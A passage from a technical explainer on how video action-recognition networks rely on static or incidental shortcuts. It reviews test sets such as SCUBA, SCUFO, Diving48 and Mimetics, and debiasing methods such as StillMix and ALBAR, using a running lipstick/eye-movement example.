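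The network therefore needed motion for far fewer clips than the simple test suggested. However, choosing informative frames favours the still version, because an ordinary clip also contains uninformative ones.

The opposite test keeps the motion and removes everything else. *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?* (Ilic, Pock and Wildes, 2022) introduces a version of UCF101 in which random dots move according to the optical flow of the original clip. Any single frame is noise, but a person becomes visible when the video plays. All the networks tested did notably worse on these videos than on the originals, whereas people did about equally well on both.

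A network that fails here must have relied on something visible in a single frame. If it succeeds, it can use motion, but it might be using the wrong motion. For example, if someone's eyes move in the original lipstick clip, the dots in that part of the picture will move too.

### Dropping clips that a list of objects gives away

*Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions* (Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues, 2025) removes test clips that are too easy instead of editing the videos. A vision-language model describes eight frames from each clip, and a language model reduces each description to a list of visible objects. A simple classifier then tries to name the action from these lists alone, which is easy for a list such as "makeup brush, makeup sponge, makeup palette".

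Matching the lists to the class names, without any training on UCF101, classified 63.3% of the test clips correctly. Training on lists from the UCF101 training clips raised this to 80.3%. Shvetsova and colleagues attribute the difference to associations particular to the dataset, such as mirrors or flowers in the background of make-up videos. Some of the difference may not reflect bias, because training also teaches the classifier which objects go with a vaguely worded label.

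They trained nine versions of the classifier with different prompts and training samples, and removed a clip only if all nine classified it correctly. This removed 73% of the test clips in UCF101 and 55% in Kinetics-400, but only 7% in Something-Something. In the first UCF101 split, that would leave about ten test clips per class.

The effect on video models varied widely. On UCF101, one model fell from 81.4% to 57.7% and another only from 99.0% to 98.1%. On Kinetics-400, one model fell from 85.0% to 71.9% and another from 61.4% to 36.9%. Scores on Something-Something fell by about two or three points. Some models also changed rank.

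A lower score on the remaining clips does not prove that a model relied on objects. Clips with clearly visible objects are probably also well lit and well framed, so removing them would make the test harder even for a model that looked only at movement. Comparing how far two models' scores drop is more informative, because both are tested on the same clips. Removing clips can also shrink some classes more than others, so Shvetsova and colleagues provide a second version that keeps the original class proportions. In that version, the score falls from 81.4% to 68.3%, which suggests that much of the drop in the first version came from the changed mix of classes.

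### Whether edited videos are hard because they look edited

In all the tests with edited videos, cutting and pasting can leave visible seams, odd lighting and missing shadows, and a network might fail because of these rather than because a cue is gone. The results of Huang and colleagues suggest that this problem is serious. When they removed the motion more carefully, the apparent effect on UCF101 fell by three quarters.

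Li and colleagues checked SCUBA videos by asking online workers whether the moving parts showed the labelled action. At least two of three workers said yes for about 96% of the UCF101 videos, 86% of the HMDB51 videos and 85% of the Kinetics videos. Half of the questions paired an edited video with a wrong label, and Li and colleagues rejected workers who got too many of these wrong. The results show that people can still recognise the action after editing. But confirming a suggested label is easier than choosing one of 101, so the percentages cannot be compared with a network's accuracy, and people may be better than networks at ignoring seams.

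HAT's same-class swap is a stronger control because it tests the network itself. Its videos are cut and pasted in the same way as the random swaps, but the new background fits the action. SlowFast classified 69.6% of them correctly, compared with 18.2% of the random swaps, so the wrong background must account for the difference of about 51 points. Accuracy on unedited clips was 78.1%, so editing itself seems to lower accuracy much less, although that figure includes clips that were unsuitable for swapping.

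Comparing different backgrounds can also help show whether networks fail because the test videos look unnatural. If that were the main problem, accuracy should be lowest on striped backgrounds. Swin-T classified 54.9% of the striped UCF101 videos correctly but only 37.6% of those with photographs of places, perhaps because a photograph can suggest a wrong action. TSM on HMDB51 showed the opposite pattern, with 26.8% on stripes and 45.1% on photographs, so the unnatural look of the stripes may well matter for that network.

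Finally, real videos can help check whether these results come from the editing. Chung and colleagues found a strong correlation between a network's accuracy on the person's action in random swaps and its accuracy on Mimetics, so the ranking of networks does not seem to be a product of the editing. The size of the effect is less certain. On ARAS, a collection of real videos of Kinetics actions in rare scenes, Swin-T scored 60.2%, compared with 74.0% on Kinetics and 41.7% on the Kinetics version of SCUBA. Editing may cause some of the additional loss on SCUBA, but ARAS videos may also keep helpful objects that SCUBA removes.

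An edited version of the eye-movement test would need a control for the seams that editing leaves. To stop the eyes in a lipstick clip, a program could copy the eyes from one frame into all the others, adjusting for the position of the head. For the control, it would cut the eyes out of each frame and put them back into the same frame, with the same blending at the edges. Both versions would have similar seams, but only the first would have still eyes. For a two-stream network, one would have to compute the optical flow after the editing and check that the edges of the patch do not add movement.

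### Choosing a test for a suspected cue

The tests are not interchangeable. Li and colleagues ranked versions of Swin-T by their scores on each set of Kinetics test videos, and the rank correlation between any two sets was below 0.75. The table matches suspicions that a preferred input might raise with tests that could confirm them.

| Suspected cue | Suitable test | Result that would support the suspicion |
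|---|---|---|
| Scenery, such as the pool in diving | SCUBA, or Action-Swap with the same-class control | Accuracy falls on a new background but not on one from the same class |
| Clothing, equipment or a typical pose | SCUFO and conflict videos | The network names the action of a frozen person |
| A large object, such as a piano | Mimetics, or removing clips that an object list gives away | Accuracy falls more than that of other networks when the object no longer helps |
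| Any static cue | Random dots that keep only the motion | The network fails although people recognise the action |
| Incidental movement, such as moving eyes | Four cells that pair each action with and without the movement | Accuracy falls for the reversed pairings in particular |

The published tests would probably all miss the last kind of cue, and relying on it could even raise a network's contrasted accuracy. Suppose a network recognises the lipstick class only from moving eyes. In the SCUBA version of a clip, the eyes still move in front of the new background, so the network gets it right. In the SCUFO version, the eyes are frozen, so the network gets it wrong. Contrasted accuracy then counts the clip as a success, just as if the network had followed the applicator to the mouth.

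The backward step that Wang and colleagues found in the kicking videos would cause the same problem, because the person stepping back is part of the moving foreground. A four-cell test would suit this case too, using clips of kicking and of waving in which a second person either steps back or stands still.

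## Changing the data or the training to remove a shortcut

Once a test has confirmed a shortcut, researchers can change the training videos or the training method. In some cases, they can improve the network without retraining it.

### A repair without retraining

In *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions*, Anders, Montavon and colleagues (2018) used attribution maps to find a weakness in C3D, a video network, and then reduced that weakness. C3D is a 3D convolutional network that reads 16 consecutive frames at a time. It was trained on Sports-1M, which contains about a million YouTube videos in 487 classes.

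For 1,000 test videos, Anders and colleagues divided the class score among the pixels by working backwards through the network and giving each unit credit in proportion to its contribution. They added up the credit within each frame to get that frame's share of the score. If all 16 frames counted equally, each would have a share of 6.25%, but the first and last frames had the largest shares. In the curve fitted to the averages, the first frame has roughly a tenth of the total and the middle frames about 4% each. Before training, the network had slightly lower shares at the ends, so this "border effect" came from training and not from the network's design.

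Anders and colleagues suspected that the snippets were too short, and that the network relied on the outermost frames to compensate. They therefore increased the step size, the spacing between the frames of a snippet, without changing the network's weights. At a step size of 2, the network reads every second frame, so 16 frames cover twice as much time. The border effect weakened, and the true class was among the network's top five guesses for about 61% of the videos, up from 60%.

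This is a small gain, and Anders and colleagues don't mention choosing the step size on separate videos. Larger steps weakened the border effect further but accuracy fell, so a weaker effect is not always better. The border effect also differs from a shortcut, because it concerns which frames the network uses rather than an incidental feature that accompanies one class. Changing the spacing of the frames would do little to stop a network from using eye movement to recognise lipstick. Preventing that requires changing what the network learns.

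### Measuring representation bias with RESOUND

Researchers can try to avoid shortcuts when they build a dataset, but they need a way to measure them. In *RESOUND*, Li and colleagues define the bias of a dataset D towards a representation φ, such as features for recognising objects, as

B(D, φ) = log(M(D, φ) / M_rnd)

M(D, φ) is the best accuracy that any algorithm can reach using only φ, and M_rnd is the accuracy of random guessing. If the two are equal, the bias is 0.

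The bias estimate used three image networks, trained to recognise objects, scenes and attributes of people. Each network's weights stayed fixed, and only a simple classifier on its features was trained. This classifier scored 25 frames from each test clip separately and averaged the results, so it could not use movement.

The table shows the bias towards objects. The last two columns follow from the formula if the logarithm is the natural one.

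| Dataset | Classes | Object bias | Largest possible bias | Accuracy from object features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH | 6 | 1.47 | 1.79 | 72% |
| HMDB51 | 51 | 3.16 | 3.93 | 46% |
| UCF101 | 101 | 4.33 | 4.62 | 75% |
| Kinetics | 400 | 4.51 | 5.99 | 23% |
| Diving48 | 48 | 1.48 | 3.87 | 9% |

Li and colleagues point out that the largest dataset, Kinetics, is also the most biased. But the maximum possible bias grows with the number of classes, which makes it hard to compare bias across datasets. For example, KTH and Diving48 have almost the same bias, although object features are enough to classify 72% of the clips in KTH and only 9% in Diving48. UCF101's bias is the closest to its maximum.

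The measure covers only the representations that someone thinks of testing, but these could include motion cues. Suppose a classifier given only the eye movement could correctly label 16 of the 18 training recordings in each of two classes, lipstick and eye make-up. Its accuracy would be 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the bias of these classes towards eye movement would be log(0.89/0.5), or about 0.58, out of a maximum of 0.69 for two classes.

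### Diving48 and its remaining static cues

One way to use the measure is to pick the least biased classes from an existing dataset. Li and colleagues tried this with three classes at a time, because searching larger combinations took too long. Three random UCF101 classes had an average object bias of 1.08, which corresponds to 98% accuracy. The best three had a bias of 0.55, which corresponds to about 58% accuracy.

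Li and colleagues also built Diving48 from videos of diving competitions. Every clip shows a diver, a board, a pool and usually spectators, so the scene gives little information about which dive it is. The 48 classes differ in the take-off, the number of somersaults and twists, and body position in flight. They obtained the labels from the information boards shown before each dive, and paid online workers to mark where each dive begins and ends. The dataset has 18,404 clips, with 16,067 for training and 2,337 for testing.

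The appearance stream of a Temporal Segment Network reached 85.1% accuracy on UCF101 but only 16.8% on the Diving48 test clips. C3D's accuracy on Diving48 rose from 11.5% with 8 input frames to 27.6% with 64, so using a longer stretch of the dive helped.

Later evidence suggests that Diving48 still contains some static cues. Li and colleagues had split the clips so that no competition fell entirely into the training set or the test set. Broomé, Pokropek and colleagues (2021), in *Recur, Attend or Convolve?*, object that networks are therefore never tested at an unfamiliar pool. (UCF101's rule is the opposite, since it keeps all clips from one source video together.)

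Broomé and colleagues trained three kinds of network on unedited clips, then tested them on clips where a plain box hid the diver and on clips where the background was blurred. They compared the networks at the points in training where each classified 30% of the unedited clips correctly. The ratios they report put the 3D convolutional network's accuracy at about 7.7% with the diver hidden and 7.6% with the background blurred. For TimeSformer, a video transformer, the figures were 7.5% and 5.9%, compared with 2.1% for guessing.

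Ideally, hiding the diver would reduce accuracy to chance. However, the box moves with the diver and changes shape, so it may reveal the path of the dive or whether the body is tucked. The blurred backgrounds were also unlike anything in training, which could explain the low scores on the clips that showed the diver. The result also differed for a larger 3D convolutional network that classified 50% of the ordinary clips correctly. It did better with only the diver visible (11.7%) than with the diver hidden (9.6%).

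Diving48 therefore resists static cues much better than UCF101 does, but not completely. Kowal and colleagues found that training on Diving48 produced about as much dynamic information as training on Kinetics, which is another reason not to assume that a network trained on Diving48 recognises movement.

### StillMix

Researchers can alter existing videos during training instead of collecting new ones. StillMix, from Li and colleagues, who also made SCUBA and SCUFO, does this in three steps.

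The first step is to train a reference network to classify the action from a single frame. This network cannot use motion, so it learns which static cues go with each class.

Second, the program runs the reference network on frames from the training videos and keeps those where the network gives one class an especially high probability. These form a bank of biased frames, such as one showing a golf course, which strongly suggests golf.

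Third, the program trains the main network on mixtures of videos and biased frames:

mixed video = λ × original video + (1 − λ) × biased frame, repeated

The program mixes a random selection of the training videos, drawing λ at random between 0 and 1 for each mixture and keeping the original video's label. A clip of someone brushing their hair might have a faint golf course over every frame and still be labelled as brushing hair. Because the golf course appears with many different labels, it becomes a poor predictor of the class.

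StillMix hardly changed accuracy on ordinary test clips. For Swin-T on UCF101, that accuracy went from 96.2% to 96.0%, while accuracy rose from 42.3% to 58.2% on SCUBA and fell from 5.8% to 3.4% on SCUFO. On Kinetics, SCUFO accuracy fell from 18.2% to 5.5% and ARAS accuracy rose from 60.2% to 62.5%. The ARAS result is valuable because it comes from real videos with rare scenes, not edited ones.

Choosing the frames with a reference network made only a small difference. Using random frames instead lowered Swin-T's contrasted accuracy from 32.1% to 31.2% on UCF101 and from 21.4% to 18.9% on HMDB51. These figures are lower than in the main results because the networks started from ImageNet rather than Kinetics. Li and colleagues explain that most frames in UCF101 contain strong static cues, so a random frame usually works too.

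### ALBAR

Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025), in *ALBAR*, change the training objective instead of the videos' appearance. For each training clip, the program also makes a frozen clip by repeating one frame. The same network processes both, and the program minimises

L = L_CE + w_adv L_adv + w_ent L_ent + w_gp L_gp

The weights w set how much each added term counts. L_CE is the ordinary classification loss for the moving clip. The other terms concern the frozen clip:

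- L_adv is the classification loss with its sign reversed, so the program lowers the probability of the correct class.
- L_ent = Σ p_c log p_c, where p_c is the probability of class c. It is lowest when all classes are equally likely.
- L_gp is the size of the gradient of the network's output with respect to the frozen clip. Keeping it small makes training more stable.

With L_adv alone, the network can still recognise the action from the frozen clip and satisfy the loss by giving a high probability to a wrong class. Fioresi and colleagues found that this happened, so they added L_ent to push the network towards giving every class the same probability.

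The table gives results in percent for Swin-T on HMDB51.

| Training | Ordinary test | SCUBA | SCUFO | Conflict videos | Contrasted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.92 | 43.93 | 20.46 | 36.58 | 27.84 |
| StillMix | 74.82 | 51.81 | 13.39 | 47.38 | 40.28 |
| ALBAR with L_adv only | 72.61 | 42.29 | 0.00 | 32.77 | 42.29 |
| ALBAR with all terms | 72.81 | 53.53 | 1.50 | 48.13 | 53.22 |
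| ALBAR and StillMix | 74.31 | 54.24 | 1.35 | 47.07 | 53.68 |

The third row shows a weakness of contrasted accuracy. With L_adv alone, the network did worse than the standard one on both SCUBA and the conflict videos, yet its contrasted accuracy was higher than StillMix's because it was wrong on every frozen clip. Since ALBAR trains directly on frozen clips, its low SCUFO score is also weaker evidence than it looks. The full method's accuracy gains of almost ten points on SCUBA and more than eleven on the conflict videos are better evidence.

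Fioresi and colleagues also corrected the UCF101 version of SCUBA, in which the boxes around people included some of the original background, such as the snow in one skiing clip. They replaced the boxes with close outlines and checked every video by hand. On the new version, standard training reached 18.8%, StillMix 24.7%, ALBAR 26.3%, and StillMix and ALBAR together 31.2%. StillMix's advantage over standard training was about six points, compared with sixteen on the old version. The remaining background may have inflated the earlier gain, although a close outline can also cut off equipment that people need to recognise the action.

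### Separating static from dynamic features

*Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki, 2025) trains two streams side by side. The unbiased stream is a TimeSformer that takes ordinary clips and makes the final prediction. The biased stream classifies the same actions without the normal frame order. In one version, it processes each frame separately and averages the results. In the other, it is a second TimeSformer that alternates between shuffled and frozen clips.

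The program then makes the unbiased stream's features as independent as possible of the biased stream's. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is large if clips that have similar features in one stream also tend to have similar features in the other. The losses for the unbiased and biased streams are

L_u = L_CE,u + β L_S,u + λ HSIC

L_b = L_CE,b + β L_S,b − λ HSIC

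L_CE is the loss for classifying the action, and L_S is the loss for classifying the scene, with targets from a separate scene classifier. The weights β and λ set the strength of the added terms. HSIC has opposite signs in the two streams' losses, so the unbiased stream is trained to make its features less statistically dependent on the biased stream's, while the biased stream is trained to increase that dependence. The program also reverses the gradient of the scene loss before it reaches the unbiased stream, so that this stream loses information about the scene and the biased stream keeps it.

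Kobayashi and colleagues tested the method with HAT's edited videos. On UCF101, the version with shuffled and frozen clips but without the scene loss reduced ordinary accuracy only from 91.8% to 91.3%. On videos that showed people against a background from another class, accuracy on the person's action rose from 19.6% to 25.7%.

Ordinary accuracy fell more on Temporal32, a set of 32 Kinetics classes that people find hard to recognise when the frames are out of order. Adding the scene loss midway through training lowered it from 80.9% to 73.9%, and raised accuracy on the person's action in swapped videos from 9.6% to 14.6%. The drop is surprising because a method that favours motion should do well on classes that require it. Perhaps the training also removed static information that the network needs to interpret the movement, such as which object is moving.

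Kobayashi and colleagues consider the scene loss important, but their results are mixed. On Temporal32, it made the network less able to name the action from the background alone. On UCF101, it had no clear benefit, and they acknowledge that its effect seems to depend on the dataset and settings.

### Why these methods can leave the eye-movement cue in place

StillMix, ALBAR and the method of Kobayashi and colleagues all act on static cues, so they need not stop a network from recognising lipstick by moving eyes. For StillMix, this follows from the mixing formula. The biased frame is the same at every moment, so it cancels out when we subtract one frame from the next:

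change in mixed video = λ × change in original video

Mixing makes the eye movement fainter, but the eyes still move in the same places at the same times, and the label is still "lipstick".

ALBAR also leaves a simple rule available. The table assumes that the eyes always move in lipstick clips and never in eye make-up clips.

| Training clip | Applicator | Eyes | Answer that ALBAR rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
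| Eye make-up | Moves | Still | Eye make-up |
| Lipstick | Moves | Move | Lipstick |
| Frozen copy of either | Still | Still | No preference |

A network can fit all three rows by detecting first whether anything is moving and then whether the eyes are moving, without using the position of the applicator. ALBAR might even make a network more likely to learn this shortcut, because the best evidence for the action, a lipstick touching the lips, is a static cue that a single frame can show. Fioresi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes no static information is useful.

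The effect of Kobayashi and colleagues' method is harder to predict. Shuffled frames still show the eyes in different positions, so the biased stream might learn to detect that they move. Training would then remove this information from the unbiased stream. But shuffled frames also show the applicator in different positions, so the unbiased stream could lose information about its movement as well. None of the three studies tests for an incidental movement. StaticDropout, which switches off units that respond to still content, has the same limit.

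### Remedies for a motion shortcut

The following remedies would fit the eye-movement cue better. They are proposals, since nobody appears to have tried them on the make-up classes.

The most direct remedy is to collect the missing combinations. Suppose the eyes move in 16 of the 18 lipstick recordings and in 2 of the 18 eye make-up recordings. Adding 14 lipstick recordings with still eyes and 14 eye make-up recordings with moving eyes would give each class 16 recordings with moving eyes and 16 with still eyes. Eye movement alone would then no longer distinguish the classes. The new recordings should also include some of the usual combinations. Otherwise, if they all came from one studio, the network could learn to reverse its rule whenever it detects that studio.

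*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that in a simple mathematical task, an incidental feature that correlates with the label as strongly as possible eventually suppresses the relevant one. This supports adding examples that break the correlation when the training data have none. Video networks are far more complicated, so the result only suggests that even a few such examples may help.

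If filming is too expensive, one could edit the eyes in existing clips. A program could freeze them, as in an edited test clip. To add movement, it could insert moving eyes from another part of the same recording, or generate them. Each clip would keep its label. Each edit should appear equally often in both classes, or the network could use the seams left by editing to tell the classes apart. Delzer and Bender's comparison on still images is encouraging because the most consistent method they tested also added altered images to the training data.

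Reweighting requires no new videos, but it only works if the dataset already contains exceptions to the shortcut. In the example above, the program could count each of the two lipstick recordings with still eyes eight times as much as the others, and do the same for the two eye make-up recordings with moving eyes. But two recordings would then make up half the weight of each class, and the network might just memorise the people in them.

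*Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes two established methods of this kind. GroupDRO reduces the loss on the group of examples with the highest loss. It requires group labels, and the groups here would be the four combinations of action and eye movement. Just Train Twice needs no group labels. It trains a network once, then trains a second time with more weight on the examples that were difficult in the first round. This method relies on the network learning the shortcut faster than the real task. If the applicator's position is easier to learn than eye movement, the difficult clips might be those where the applicator is hidden, and giving them more weight could strengthen the shortcut.

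One could also adapt the method of Kobayashi and colleagues by giving the biased stream only the optical flow around the eyes. The independence term would then remove eye movement specifically, and the main network could keep using the applicator. The biased stream would have to exclude head movement, or the main network might lose useful information about the rest of the face. *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* (2026) uses a related idea for answering questions about videos, deliberately training a bias model on questions that a shortcut is enough to answer. For example, a question may ask what would happen without the yellow ball when the correct answer is an event that happens in the video anyway.

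*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) avoids retraining. It looks for directions in a trained image network's features that correspond to incidental concepts, and suppresses them. This substantially improved accuracy on the worst-performing group in two standard image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. It could work for the make-up classes if the video classifier represents eye movement separately from applicator movement, but nobody has shown that it does.

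### Lower accuracy and replacement shortcuts

Removing a shortcut can lower accuracy on the original test set, because the shortcut still works there. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, measured this drop on 50 Kinetics classes. They doubled the training set by adding a copy of each video with the people placed on an unrelated background. They also trained a network on videos of the people alone, and another, Weighted Focus, that takes both the full video and the people alone as input and learns how much to weight each. The table gives their results in percent. The "swapped" columns are for test videos with a background from another class.

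| Training | Ordinary test | Swapped: person's action | Swapped: background's action | Mimetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.9 | 9.6 | 23.4 | 6.9 |
| Standard, with new backgrounds | 46.6 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 10.2 |
| People only | 23.5 | 23.3 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| Weighted Focus | 52.0 | 12.8 | 19.6 | 7.9 |
| Weighted Focus, with new backgrounds | 23.9 | 22.5 | 1.9 | 10.1 |

Adding videos with new backgrounds raised the standard network's accuracy on the person's action in swapped videos by about five points, but lowered its accuracy on the ordinary test by about three. This seems reasonable if the network will meet unfamiliar scenes. The same videos lowered Weighted Focus's accuracy on that test by 28 points, to about the level of the network trained on people alone, so it had probably almost stopped using the background. It therefore lost useful context as well as shortcuts. Without the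 added videos, Weighted Focus improved on every test, although some of its gain could come from the extra input and processing.

Training can also replace one shortcut with another. ActorCutMix and FAME are earlier methods that train networks on foregrounds placed in front of other backgrounds. In Li and colleagues' tests, FAME raised Swin-T's accuracy on the HMDB51 version of SCUBA from 43.9% to 51.4%, but its accuracy on the frozen SCUFO videos also rose, from 20.5% to 26.9%. On UCF101, ActorCutMix raised SCUFO accuracy from 5.8% to 11.9%. Li and colleagues conclude that these networks improved partly by relying more on static cues in the foreground, such as clothing. The increase did not occur with every network and dataset, and some of it may have occurred because the networks had become used to people on strange backgrounds.

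If a researcher balanced eye movement across the two make-up classes, the network could use closed eyelids or head movement instead. Accuracy on UCF101 might not fall, since these cues could work just as well there. The researcher would therefore have to compute the preferred inputs again after retraining and film a new set of test clips for each cue these inputs suggest.
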